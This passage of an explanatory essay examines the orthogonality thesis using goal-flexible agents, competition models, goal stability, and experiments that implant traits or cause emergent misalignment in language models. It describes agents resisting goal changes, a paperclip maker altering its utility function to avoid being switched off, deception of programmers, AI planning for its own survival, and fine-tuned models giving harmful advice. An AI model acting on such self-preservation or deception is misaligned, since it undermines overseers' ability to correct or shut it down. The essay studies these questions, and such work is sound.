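The planner needed at least 30 minutes to complete a 300-step episode, or ten seconds of simulated movement. The standard version of Meta Motivo took 12 seconds, including the time to work out what its new goal required. This is the slowdown that Beren describes, although the exact times depend on how the researchers wrote the programs.

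The shares probably understate how well Meta Motivo did, because Tirinzoni and colleagues reported the specialists' best result from five training runs but Meta Motivo's average. They also asked 50 people to watch clips. These judges found that the two kinds of agent succeeded at the reward tasks about equally often, and they considered Meta Motivo's movements more human-like 83% of the time. But Meta Motivo struggled with movements on the ground, which were unlike most of its recordings, and it couldn't handle objects.

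A flexible agent can also require less training than specialists when there are many goals. Each online training run in the study used 30 million steps of interaction, so 45 specialists would need 1.35 billion steps even with one run each. Meta Motivo used 30 million for all 45 goals. A specialist is the better choice for a single goal, but someone with 45 goals might accept Meta Motivo's lower scores.

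Performance still varies a lot with the method and the task. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) compares several methods on tasks with a maximum score of 1,000. Forward-backward representations scored 977 at making a simulated walker flip, while the paper's own, newer method scored 493. A third method did best at making the walker run, with 451. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) describes forward-backward methods as the state of the art, partly because they need little computation once the goal is specified.

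Someone still has to tell the agent what the goal is. Existing methods assume that the agent receives a set of example states with their rewards, as Bagot and Lefort (2026) point out in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*. Touati and colleagues used 10,000 such examples for most tasks. Bagot and Lefort propose a method in which the agent instead tries out its own policies and learns from the results which one earns the most reward.

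In all of these experiments, the researchers picked tasks that people would recognise, such as standing and jumping, rather than choosing goals at random, and Meta Motivo's training favoured human movements. The results therefore show that an agent can take on many goals late with a moderate loss of performance, but not that the loss would be the same for every goal. They also provide little evidence about how much performance an agent loses by having a fixed goal, because the specialists that set the 100% standard had fixed goals themselves.

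### Playing to win and playing to lose

Some chess programs also play antichess, in which each player tries to lose all their pieces. A player who can capture must do so, and the king can be captured like any other piece. Fairy-Stockfish, derived from the champion chess engine Stockfish, plays both games and many others. Users can define new games in a configuration file.

The extra code that makes Fairy-Stockfish more general also makes it less than half as fast as Stockfish at ordinary chess and more than 100 Elo points weaker, according to *Playing strength*, a page of the project's documentation. On the Elo scale, which rates chess players, a player 100 points weaker should score about 36% against the stronger one. The slowdown is smaller when the programs use neural networks to evaluate positions.

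The page also compares Fairy-Stockfish with Multi-Variant Stockfish, another program that plays several games. Fairy-Stockfish was 109 points weaker at chess but 76 points stronger at antichess, giving it expected scores of about 35% and 61%. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the chess result comes from a version without a neural network and the page doesn't specify whether the antichess result does too. But there is no sign that a program has to play badly when its aim is to lose its pieces.

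Fairy-Stockfish lies between the two designs. It uses the same search for every game, but it can load a separate neural network for antichess to help judge how good a position is.

Losing all one's pieces, the goal of antichess, takes a lot of foresight. In 2016 Mark Watkins completed a proof that White can force a win by first moving the king's pawn one square. According to *Antichess*, a post on the chess site Lichess, the proof took more than five years, covers 694 million positions and would have taken a single-core computer 200 to 300 years. The post also describes a later project that used two programs derived from Stockfish and found a win in fewer than 80 moves. Multi-Variant Stockfish was better at spotting quick forced wins in the opening, and Fairy-Stockfish was better at improving a position slowly.

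Antichess reverses the goal of chess, but it also makes captures compulsory, which changes what the players can do. An experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crazyhouse* (Czech, 2019) comes closer to changing only the goal. It used three versions of chess with the same legal moves and similar starting positions. Chess960 shuffles the back row but keeps the usual aim. In King of the Hill a player can also win by moving the king to the centre, and in Three-Check by giving check three times.

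Czech trained one neural network for each version on games between strong human players, and another on all three together. The joint network received a label telling it which version it was playing. The table shows how often each network correctly predicted the human player's move:

| Game | Trained on this game only | Joint training, best moment for this game | Joint training, one network for all three |
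|---|---|---|---|
| Chess960 | 51.4% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| King of the Hill | 50.9% | 51.8% | 32.5% |
| Three-Check | 55.9% | 57.0% | 36.7% |

Joint training helped with each game, presumably because the games have so much in common. But the network kept swinging between them, and Czech couldn't find a point in training when it was good at all three. When it was best at Chess960, it was far worse at the other two. Training for each goal separately caused no difficulty. One would expect these results if skill and goal are fused, but this is a single experiment from 2019 with a fairly small network, and better training might have solved the problem.

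### Is 95% efficiency enough?

Even if an arbitrary goal makes an agent only slightly less efficient, the difference could matter in a competition. In December 2015, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed over whether 95% efficiency was enough or it had to approach 100%.

Yudkowsky suggested that a machine pursuing human values with 95% cognitive efficiency and equally good technology would be at no real disadvantage in colonising other galaxies or in a rapid race to take over the world, and at not much of one in a slower race. Christiano replied that the loss from the missing 5% would be "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic", and used a toy model to estimate it.

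In the model, two projects compete and the more productive one takes over the world. Each project's productivity follows a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of a factor of 2, so about two thirds of the time it is between half and twice its typical value.

It is easiest to measure luck in doublings. Each project's luck then follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling. The difference between two independent projects' luck has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 doublings. A project with 95% of its rival's typical productivity is 0.074 doublings behind, because log₂(0.95) = −0.074. It wins if its luck beats its rival's by more than that. Since 0.074 is only about 0.05 standard deviations, it wins almost half the time. The general formula is

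chance of winning = Φ(log₂(h) ÷ √2)

where h is the handicapped project's typical productivity as a fraction of its rival's, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. Christiano gave only the figure for 95%, but the same method works for larger handicaps:

| Productivity compared with rival | Doublings behind | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.07 | 48% |
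| 50% | 1 | 24% |
| 10% | 3.32 | 1% |

Meta Motivo's 72% reflects how much performance an agent loses by receiving its goal late, and a paperclip maker could have its goal from the start. The figure is also a share of a reward in a simulation, which doesn't measure productivity. It would therefore be a mistake to put 72% into this formula and conclude that a paperclip maker would win 37% of the time.

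Christiano notes that this result depends on his assumptions. The handicap matters more if luck averages out over time. If each project's luck changed independently in each of 100 periods, and the project with the higher average (measured in doublings) won, a project with a 5% handicap would win only about 30% of the time. The handicap also matters more if productivity varies less or there are more competitors. Among ten otherwise equal projects, a 5% handicap would lower one project's chance of winning from 10% to about 8.9%, a larger proportional loss than in a race between two. Given his other views, Christiano put the loss from a 5% gap at perhaps tenths of a percent, and hoped that even a little international coordination could avoid it.

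The model also treats the handicap as fixed, but an agent that improves itself might fall further behind with each improvement. If it gained 5% less than its rival each time, it would have less than half its rival's productivity after 14 rounds. The model ignores the possibility that a handicapped project starts with more computers or money, and twice the resources could make up for half the efficiency. It also assumes that one project takes everything, whereas several might coexist or make a deal. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that in a long competition, selection might remove even slightly inefficient agents.

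Christiano was more worried about misjudging the size of the handicap. He thought it was easy to argue sloppily that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective. In his model, an agent at 10% would win about one race in a hundred, and an agent at 0.0001% would essentially never win. He preferred to aim for efficiency approaching 100%, unless that proves unachievable, because a stricter standard makes such mistakes harder to hide.

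That is a sensible standard for people designing AI, but it is stricter than Armstrong's question requires. A paperclip maker 95% or even 50% as efficient as the best possible agent would still be an extremely capable algorithm.

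## Whether the goal would last as the agent grew more capable

A machine could begin with the goal of making paperclips, pursue it efficiently for years and then lose it. In 2012 a commenter on Armstrong's draft pointed out that his opponents need only claim that every goal except the right one is unstable. They could still accept that an efficient agent can have any goal. On this view, an agent whose goal could change even slightly would soon drift to the right one.

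A pencil balanced on its tip is unstable because the further it leans, the harder gravity pulls it over. Suppose, similarly, that a machine's deviation from its original goal doubled each time it revised itself. After 20 revisions, a deviation of one part in a million would have grown about a millionfold, and little of the goal might remain. If each revision halved the deviation instead, it would shrink towards zero.

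This denial is harder to refute than the claim that no efficient agent can have goal G, because a single efficient paperclip maker would not disprove it. It concerns goal stability, which is whether an agent keeps its final goal while it learns, reflects or modifies itself. The commenter thought this weaker denial was enough for practical purposes. If it were true, people could build a harmful AI only deliberately, because an AI that acquired a bad goal by accident would lose it as it grew more capable. Armstrong answered that he would see whether he could fit value drift into his argument.

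Random errors wouldn't support the commenter's view, because an error that destroyed a paperclip goal could easily put another pointless goal in its place. For the view to hold, something has to push goals in one direction. People have suggested moral reflection, changes in the agent's concepts, and competition between agents.

### Would a very intelligent machine see that paperclips are worthless?

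Many critics of the orthogonality thesis are moral realists, who think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone believes about them. They argue that a machine able to take over the world would have to reason well about almost everything, including things that nobody can observe, such as mathematics. Nobody can observe moral truths either, but these critics hold that people have discovered some by thinking, so a much better thinker should discover more. They would find it odd for a machine to become skilled at choosing means without becoming skilled at the rest of reasoning. They conclude that once the machine understood that suffering is bad and paperclips are worthless, it would change its goal, just as people overcome some of their evolved instincts.

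These critics think it proves little that we can imagine a brilliant paperclip maker. We can also imagine a being that reasons superbly about everything except evolution, which it rejects, but nobody expects a superintelligence to reject evolution. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that the paperclip maker would have to master human moral philosophy to deceive people, yet never use it to question its own goal. He accepts that this is possible, but denies that it is trivial.

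A commenter on the 2012 draft suggested a more specific mechanism. A machine might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain level, and that ability might lead every agent to the same goal. Armstrong asked why philosophical ability would have this effect if mathematical ability wouldn't. The commenter replied that humans may not have real goals, only habits and vague values that they express in words. If evolution nearly always produces agents like us, philosophy may be the only way for such agents to get real goals. This may be true of people, but it gives a machine that already has a definite goal no reason to drop it.

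In his Arbital entry, Yudkowsky answers the realists by extending Hume's distinction between facts and values. When a paperclip maker considers rewriting its own code, it predicts how many paperclips would exist if it ran the new version, which is a question of fact. Moral truths may well exist, but the machine isn't trying to find them. It doesn't assess whether the new code is justified, so it can keep making paperclips without being mistaken about justification.

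The agent could still know a great deal about morality, in the sense of predicting what people will call right or wrong. An atheist can know exactly what a religion forbids without feeling any need to obey. Yudkowsky uses the name "universalist moral internalism" for the view that moral knowledge must motivate anyone who has it. Someone who holds this view can say the agent doesn't truly understand morality. But if the agent predicts every moral judgement correctly, and lacking "true" understanding doesn't hurt its other predictions, it won't be any slower at making paperclips.

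In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) ask what you could say to a machine that was about to turn your atoms into paperclips. If it had made a mathematical mistake, you could point that out. Otherwise, it would care only whether sparing you would eventually lead to more paperclips.

A moral realist can object that this assumes what needs proving, because the dispute is about whether a brilliant machine could be so indifferent to moral reasons. But some realists agree with Armstrong. They distinguish reasoning well, for example by weighing evidence and avoiding contradictions, from responding correctly to what matters. On their view, Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays could be perfectly intelligent and still be unwise. One of them says that reasoning leads a thinker towards a coherent outlook,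 but that there are many such outlooks and nothing about the true one distinguishes it from the others. This seems the best answer to the analogy with mathematics, since false mathematical claims tend to lead to contradictions, whereas nobody has found a contradiction in wanting paperclips.

### The Gandhi pill

Yudkowsky also argues that a capable agent would resist losing its goal. Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want anyone to die. In the same way, an intelligent paperclip maker would refuse a change that made it care about all sapient life, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

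For an agent with utility function U, the argument is that it should adopt a new function V only if

E[U | it adopts V] > E[U | it keeps U]

where E means the expected value. The agent uses its old function on both sides. If it expects to make a million paperclips with its present goal and a thousand as a philanthropist, it keeps its present goal. A machine that wanted to kill people would refuse a pill that made it gentle for the same reason that Gandhi refuses his.

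Bostrom therefore counted keeping one's final goal among the instrumental goals that most agents would share. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites some support from Gallow, who still found a bias towards preserving one's desires in a separate analysis of such goals.

The argument assumes that the agent judges the future by the goal it has now. Participants in an online discussion of goal preservation wrote down this assumption and an alternative to it:

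judging by the present goal: maximise Σ U_now(s_t)

judging by the goal at the time: maximise Σ U_t(s_t)

Here s_t is the state of the world on day t, U_now is the agent's utility function today and U_t is the one it will have on day t. Suppose an agent can make 10 paperclips a day for 10 days, or give itself a new goal that awards 1,000 points a day for doing nothing. Keeping the paperclip goal scores 100 under both formulas. Switching scores 0 under the first and 10,000 under the second, so an agent that followed the second would abandon paperclips at once.

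Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. A critic of the paper gives a simplified version of one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button, and she doesn't press it. On the first day she paints, as her goal requires. On the second day she stops, but by then she no longer has the goal. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time, so she never chooses her means irrationally.

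The critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and must keep that goal to get one. Southan responds that she can judge the future by her present goal and still consider the failure to get a blue wall irrelevant, because she will no longer have the goal when the failure happens.

The critic is right if Marian wants a blue wall, but not if she wants only to succeed at whatever goals she has at the time. Southan and colleagues argue that it wouldn't be irrational for AIs to abandon their goals, but they don't predict that AIs will. Even if they are right, a designer could build an agent that follows the first formula, and it would try to keep its goal. Still, their argument is a good reason not to assume that every capable agent would do the same.

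### When changing the goal serves the goal

The rule that leads Gandhi to refuse the pill can also lead an agent to change its own goals. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maker that expects its programmers to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, and makes its code easier to read so that they can check the change.

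Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of surviving with its old goal and would then make a million paperclips, for an average of 100,000. With the new goal, it has a 90% chance of surviving and would then make half a million, for an average of 450,000. The agent should therefore change its goal, even by the standard of the old one, because changing produces more paperclips on average. After the change, it will no longer want to turn the programmers into paperclips when it becomes powerful enough to do so.

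For a change like this to be worthwhile, the agent must expect it to lead to better results as judged by its old utility function. The agent must also care how other agents treat it, and they must be able to see at least part of its utility function. Miller and colleagues think such changes could also help in bargaining. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, but if both feel that way, they will both get nothing.

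Their oddest example is a paperclip maker that expects to meet enemies. It changes its utility function so that green paperclips cause it enormous harm, and tells everyone. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of increasing the total number of paperclips.

A series of such changes can end in disaster for the original goal. A paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker might form an alliance in which each comes to value both products equally. A third, powerful machine then threatens war unless they love thumbtacks and hate paperclips. They agree because the extra thumbtacks make up for having no paperclips under their shared goal, and the paperclip maker ends up hating paperclips. It could have prevented this by refusing in advance any later change that would be a loss under its original goal, but its allies would then have trusted it less.

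Miller and colleagues present these cases as violations of the orthogonality thesis, because a more intelligent agent would understand bargaining better and so change its goal. But they accept that the thesis fully applies to an agent far more powerful than everyone around it. Their cases refute only the claim that nearly every combination of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment. An agent can have a good reason to give up its goal without discovering that the goal was wrong. A machine whose goal was killing people would find such bargains less attractive than a paperclip maker would, since a change that made people safe would usually mean far fewer deaths.

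### Can an agent keep its goal while rewriting itself?

An agent that wants to keep its goal may still fail. Yudkowsky notes that the simplest descriptions of unlimited agents leave out self-modification, so in theory, reflecting on itself might force an agent towards a particular utility function. Researchers have tried to rule this out by designing "tiling" agents, named after the repeating pattern of identical tiles, which approve a successor only if it will pursue the same goal.

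The obvious design is an agent that replaces itself only after proving that its successor will act well. The successor will also act on proofs, so the agent must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. It cannot do this if both use the same consistent formal system, because Löb's theorem shows that such a system can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but the next successor will need a still weaker one. If the agent starts with 100 levels of strength to give up, the chain ends after 100 replacements.

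Later designs avoid this by giving the agent probabilities for mathematical statements it can't prove. These designs, described earlier, work with any utility function but are extremely slow. They are good evidence that self-reference itself doesn't favour kind goals, but they don't show that an agent using a practical amount of computing power could keep whatever goal it had.

An agent with limited computing power would have to modify itself without perfect knowledge or reasoning. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that being able to self-modify does not harm perfectly rational agents. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that it can harm imperfect ones. They consider agents that sometimes choose badly, have slightly wrong values, misunderstand their environment or give the wrong weight to the future.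 Self-modification can make such an agent's performance decline exponentially, and can gradually misalign one that started with human values.

A machine that is slightly too impatient might accept a modification that makes more paperclips today but makes it even more impatient tomorrow. The new version would then choose the next modification. If each change preserved 99% of the machine's performance, about 37% would be left after 100 changes. This kind of drift makes agents worse at achieving anything, so it gives little support to the idea that they drift towards the right goal. It also threatens the goal of being kind as much as the goal of making paperclips.

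The agent's design affects how hard it is to prevent drift. If the goal is a separate piece of code, the agent can copy it unchanged into each new version. Suppose it keeps three copies, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption, and uses the version that at least two of them share. The chance that two or more copies are corrupt is about 0.03%. This protects the code, but not how the agent interprets it. In a trained network, the goal may not be stored separately, so the agent would have to retrain and test each successor.

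Christiano's suspicion that powerful systems might be able to pursue only certain goals is partly about this retraining. An agent may be able to properly supervise its own parts only on goals that depend directly on its sensory data, such as a high reading on its paperclip counter.

People who want to build safe agents face the same difficulty. *Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes an AI that places no value on continuing to exist, but concedes that nobody has proved this property would survive self-modification or growing abilities. Earlier proposals for AIs that accept correction also lack such a proof.

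### What is a paperclip in a world without solid objects?

Even an agent that copied its goal perfectly might come to understand the world so differently that the goal no longer made sense. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this point as part of her case for the "obliqueness thesis". She argues that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same. In her view, an agent's values also change as it becomes more intelligent, though not all agents end up with the same values. She calls this "oblique" because, on a graph of intelligence against goals, it would look like neither a right angle nor a single diagonal line.

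One of Taylor's arguments is that an agent's values could change as it became more intelligent, because it would notice inconsistencies in them. A simple agent might prefer steel to brass, brass to copper and copper to steel. If it would give up one paperclip for each swap it prefers, a trader could offer it three swaps in turn and leave it with the same metal and three fewer paperclips. If the agent became more intelligent, it would notice the problem and change one of its preferences.

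This effect is real, but it removes inconsistent goals rather than pointless ones. A machine that always prefers more paperclips to fewer has no inconsistency to correct. Taylor accepts that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible, and is confident only in rejecting the strong form of the thesis.

Another of Taylor's arguments is that nobody can always separate an agent's beliefs from its values by watching what it does. Suppose an agent must choose between two factory sites:

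| Site | Paperclips in a wet year | Paperclips in a dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Riverside | 60 | 20 |
| Hilltop | 30 | 30 |

One agent thinks wet and dry years are equally likely and values all paperclips equally. It gives the riverside site a score of 40 and the hilltop site 30. Another agent thinks wet years are twice as likely as dry ones, but values paperclips made in wet years half as much as those made in dry years. It gives the riverside 26.7 and the hilltop 20. Both agents choose the riverside, and they would agree about any other pair of sites, because the second agent's scores are always two thirds of the first's.

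Taylor infers that if intelligence changes beliefs, it probably changes values too, but considers this argument weaker than the one about consistency. The argument about beliefs shows that an agent's behaviour can leave its values ambiguous, but engineers who had written the agent's probabilities and scoring rule as separate pieces of code would know which was which.

The argument about concepts is harder to answer. Suppose a machine's first model of the world is a list of solid objects, each with a label, and its utility is the number labelled "paperclip". It then learns physics and replaces the list with a description of quantum fields. The new description has no objects in it, let alone labels, so the old utility function has nothing to count. The machine needs a translation T that turns a state of the new model into a list of objects:

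U_new(x) = U_old(T(x))

Here x is a state of the world in the new physics. For paperclips in a drawer, any sensible translation gives the same answer. A one-gram steel paperclip is about 10^22 atoms that stay close together in a stable shape, and the machine can learn to recognise such patterns.

But sensible translations differ on unfamiliar cases. One might count only clips that can hold sheets of paper, while another might count any piece of steel with the right shape, however small. If a million atoms are enough for the shape, a gram of steel would yield one paperclip under the first translation and about 10^16 under the second. Two machines that started with the same goal and learned the same physics would therefore fill space with different things, one with ordinary paperclips and the other with microscopic pieces of steel.

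Taylor doubts that this problem has a satisfactory solution. Moving from one theory to another usually distorts the old concepts somewhat, and choosing the translation that distorts them least requires a way to measure distortion, which looks like another preference. Someone in the discussion replied that there may be a general method for translating goals from any set of concepts to any other, and that failing to find one so far is only weak evidence that none exists.

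Some goals don't survive when an agent learns more about the world. Miller and colleagues mention a machine that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then discovers that there is no heaven. Paperclips are different, because physics explains what they are without showing that they don't exist. A physicist who knows that steel is mostly empty space can still set out to buy paperclips.

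The goal of killing people involves similar choices. A machine that learned to copy minds would have to decide whether someone dies when their body is destroyed but a copy survives. A machine built to protect people would face the same question, so changing concepts are no more of an obstacle to cruel goals than to kind ones. Changing concepts also affect restrictions on how an agent may think. *Existential Indifference* considers forbidding an AI to plan for its own survival, but acknowledges that a capable system might plan for the same thing under another description, such as "task continuity".

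So an agent's goal may become more precise, or change in meaning, as the agent's understanding of physics improves. This makes it harder to predict what a paperclip maker would eventually do. But neither of the translations above gives the machine any reason to spare the people whose atoms it could use. Taylor roughly guesses that intelligence and values are only three degrees from moving together completely, and one commenter guessed 60, but Taylor admits that it isn't clear what the number measures.

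### Would competition eliminate narrow goals?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the April 2026 essay that accepts a paperclip maker as a possible design, goes further than Taylor. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, it argues that values drift towards intelligence for its own sake. An agent with that goal becomes better at surviving and competing just by pursuing it. Over time, according to the essay, such agents should displace agents that want paperclips, although they might be no kinder to us.

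The essay's main argument is that pursuing a narrow goal takes extra computation. A paperclip maker has to keep its concept of a paperclip coherent as its understanding of physics changes. It has to keep treating paperclips as its final goal after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and reject changes that would make its motives more adaptive. It also has to keep translating between physics and bits of bent wire, which its rivals don't have to do.

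The essay doesn't estimate how much computing this translation takes, and the amount might be tiny. A machine working on a fusion reactor doesn't need to check the definition of a paperclip at every step. If the amount is fixed, it also takes up a smaller share of the machine's computing as the machine grows. A translation that uses 10^15 operations a second would take up a tenth of a machine that performs 10^16, but only a billionth of one that performs 10^24.

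In reply to arguments like this, Yudkowsky says that a paperclip maker doesn't have to love science to do it well. If you can see that studying electromagnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips, so can the machine. The essay accepts this but argues that agents must also survive reflection and surprises.

That response has some merit. If you train an agent to win the video game Minecraft by rewarding it only for victory, it will probably fail, because it almost never wins by chance and so has nothing to learn from. Rewarding it for exploring and gathering resources works much better, so a reward for something generally useful can produce a more capable agent than a reward for the goal itself. But this applies to learning from scratch. A machine that already understands the game can explore because exploring helps it win.

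A commenter on the essay objected that even the strong form is about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design, in a universe without competitors. Competition does favour some goals over others. But the objection is right as far as Armstrong's question is concerned, because a machine that could make paperclips efficiently for a thousand years is possible even if a rival would have destroyed it. The essay would be relevant to his question only if a narrow goal hampered the agent so much that it no longer counted as efficient.

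It's also uncertain whether competition rewards intelligence. Another commenter pointed out that ants are very successful without being clever, and suggested that many simple, fast-copying programs might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The essay's author replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. A third commenter noted that there are endless ways to become more intelligent, such as exploring different branches of mathematics. So agents that all valued intelligence might still want very different things.

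### The argument from evolution

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, published in August 2026, gives a biological reason to doubt that a capable agent could stick to one narrow goal. Francis Heylighen argues in it that evolution has given animals many "vicarious selectors", internal mechanisms that reject dangerous choices before they prove fatal. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that may be poisonous. Humans have a huge number of these mechanisms, which often conflict. Heylighen considers the conflict useful, because a fear that was outweighed a moment ago can take over when someone hears a twig crack.

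These mechanisms also direct attention to what is relevant. Without them, Heylighen thinks, an agent would have far too many possibilities to consider, a difficulty known as the frame problem. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30^60 possible sequences, or about 4 × 10^88. A paperclip factory is harder to plan for because the list of possible obstacles is endless. For example, its owner could replace wooden parts with metal to keep out termites, but metal rusts. He concludes that no physical computer could evaluate everything relevant to a single fixed goal, and that a machine that pursued only paperclips would be too inflexible to be very intelligent.

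Chess programs are a strong counterexample. They have a single fixed goal and beat every human player while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves, because they are good at judging which positions are promising. Fairy-Stockfish does the same when its goal is to lose all its pieces. An agent could likewise learn what is relevant to making paperclips. It wouldn't need a list of every obstacle, just as a steel company doesn't.

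Heylighen grants that more computing greatly improves performance at chess, but thinks societies, markets and the weather are too uncertain for the same approach to work. This uncertainty may limit what any machine can achieve, but it would limit a machine devoted to human welfare at least as much. He also argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models, because they learn human values and human knowledge from the same texts. Even if he is right, other AI designs might keep values and knowledge separate.

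### An agent with no rivals

Competition can't eliminate the goal of an agent that has no competitors. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats this as the strongest objection to its argument. A machine with a stupid goal would only have to win once, and could then stop any rival from appearing. But according to the essay, the winner would still need intelligence to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its own descendants.

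This gives the machine a reason to stay intelligent, but not to stop wanting paperclips. Goal drift in its descendants is a more serious problem. A radio signal from a copy at the nearest star would take more than four years to arrive, so a copy whose goal drifted could become a rival before the original found out. A machine that expanded through space would therefore need to preserve its goal reliably, and nobody has yet shown how to do that with few resources. Alternatively, it could stay in one solar system and still make an immense number of paperclips.

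A commenter on a draft of the essay thought the whole dispute depends on whether such an agent could keep its goal. The commenter believed it couldn't keep every goal, because some contain hidden contradictions that the agent would eventually discover. But for easy, narrow goals that engineers could specify exactly and build into a chip, the only real obstacles would be time, money and power. Making paperclips of a specified size and material looks like such a goal.

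The essay lists several findings that would count against the selection argument, such as AI models keeping their training targets as their concepts change, or self-modifying systems protecting whatever goals they inherited.

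## What experiments on trained AI models show

The sixth consequence in Armstrong's list is that no programme of rewards and penalties could train a highly efficient agent to pursue a goal that is out of reach. Researchers can now test something close to this by training AI models towards odd or harmful ends and measuring what happens. Most of these experiments use language models, which first learn to predict text from a huge collection of human writing. Developers then train the models further. In fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers or documents. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's own attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

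Such an experiment counts against the sixth consequence only if the model stays capable and acquires a goal rather than just a habit. It also matters whether the model's other values stay the same, because if nobody can change one value without changing the others, people have less freedom to choose a model's goals than "orthogonality" implies.

### Implanting a trait on purpose

The direct approach is to pick an odd trait and train a model to have it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download, each to have one of 14 traits, such as flattery, self-promotion, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They trained some copies on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the trait, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, that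 had the trait, and then told these copies that they were PRISM-4. By varying the training they made 56 models, and every one showed its trait more strongly than the original Llama did.

The researchers tested three of the models for lost ability, and on average these kept 95.4% of the original model's performance on four tests of following instructions. But the models sometimes invented facts they couldn't know, such as PRISM-4's exact size, or wandered off the topic. An early batch of models had a worse problem. They learned to write the user's next message themselves, because about 11% of the examples in one stage of training mistakenly contained a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. The worst-affected model did this in about two thirds of its answers on a targeted test, before the researchers corrected the data and retrained it.

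Most of these traits are habits, such as flattering people, that don't require a plan. A secret loyalty is more like a goal, but the researchers measured how often it showed up in conversation, not whether the model could overcome obstacles to serve its favoured side. They also gave the models the name PRISM-4 before each test, so the models were playing a role.

An implanted value can fade easily with further training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, against 40% for a version trained on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison is uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text. The model also became more compassionate towards humans,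 whom the documents didn't cover, and it lost no ability on standard tests. But its advantage disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned it on 5,000 ordinary examples that had nothing to do with animals. The unrelated training removed the model's compassion without the model reflecting on it and rejecting it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model to behave harmfully in one subject can also make it behave harmfully in others. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some that called for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes its discovery and the many later studies of it.

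In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. A copy trained on incorrect car advice told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank. The copies trained on correct answers didn't become misaligned, so fine-tuning on the questions alone wasn't the cause.

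Wang and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning, which is closer to what Armstrong had in mind. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving incorrect answers in four fields. It became more misaligned as training went on. A reward is only a number, so the model couldn't have picked up a villain's style by copying examples. They suggest that the model already had an internal representation of bad conduct in general, which the rewards strengthened. Later versions were less coherent, so they reported the last one that gave incoherent answers less than 5% of the time.

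Domingues and colleagues measured the loss of ability more systematically. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, and tested all 104 results on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. They left out test questions from the field the model had trained on. They then expressed each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

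shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived people in 60% of tests before training and 80% afterwards, its shift is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5. For 12 of the datasets, the researchers trained a control copy on the same questions with good answers, and these controls hardly shifted.

| Model | Average shift | Change in ability (percentage points) | Change in share of coherent answers (percentage points) |
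|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Ability here means the average score on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. It changed by less than two points in six of the eight models, so a model can become misaligned without losing much ability. The last column is less favourable to Armstrong's view, because six models gave coherent answers much less often. An agent that is often incoherent isn't very efficient, even if it still does well on tests.

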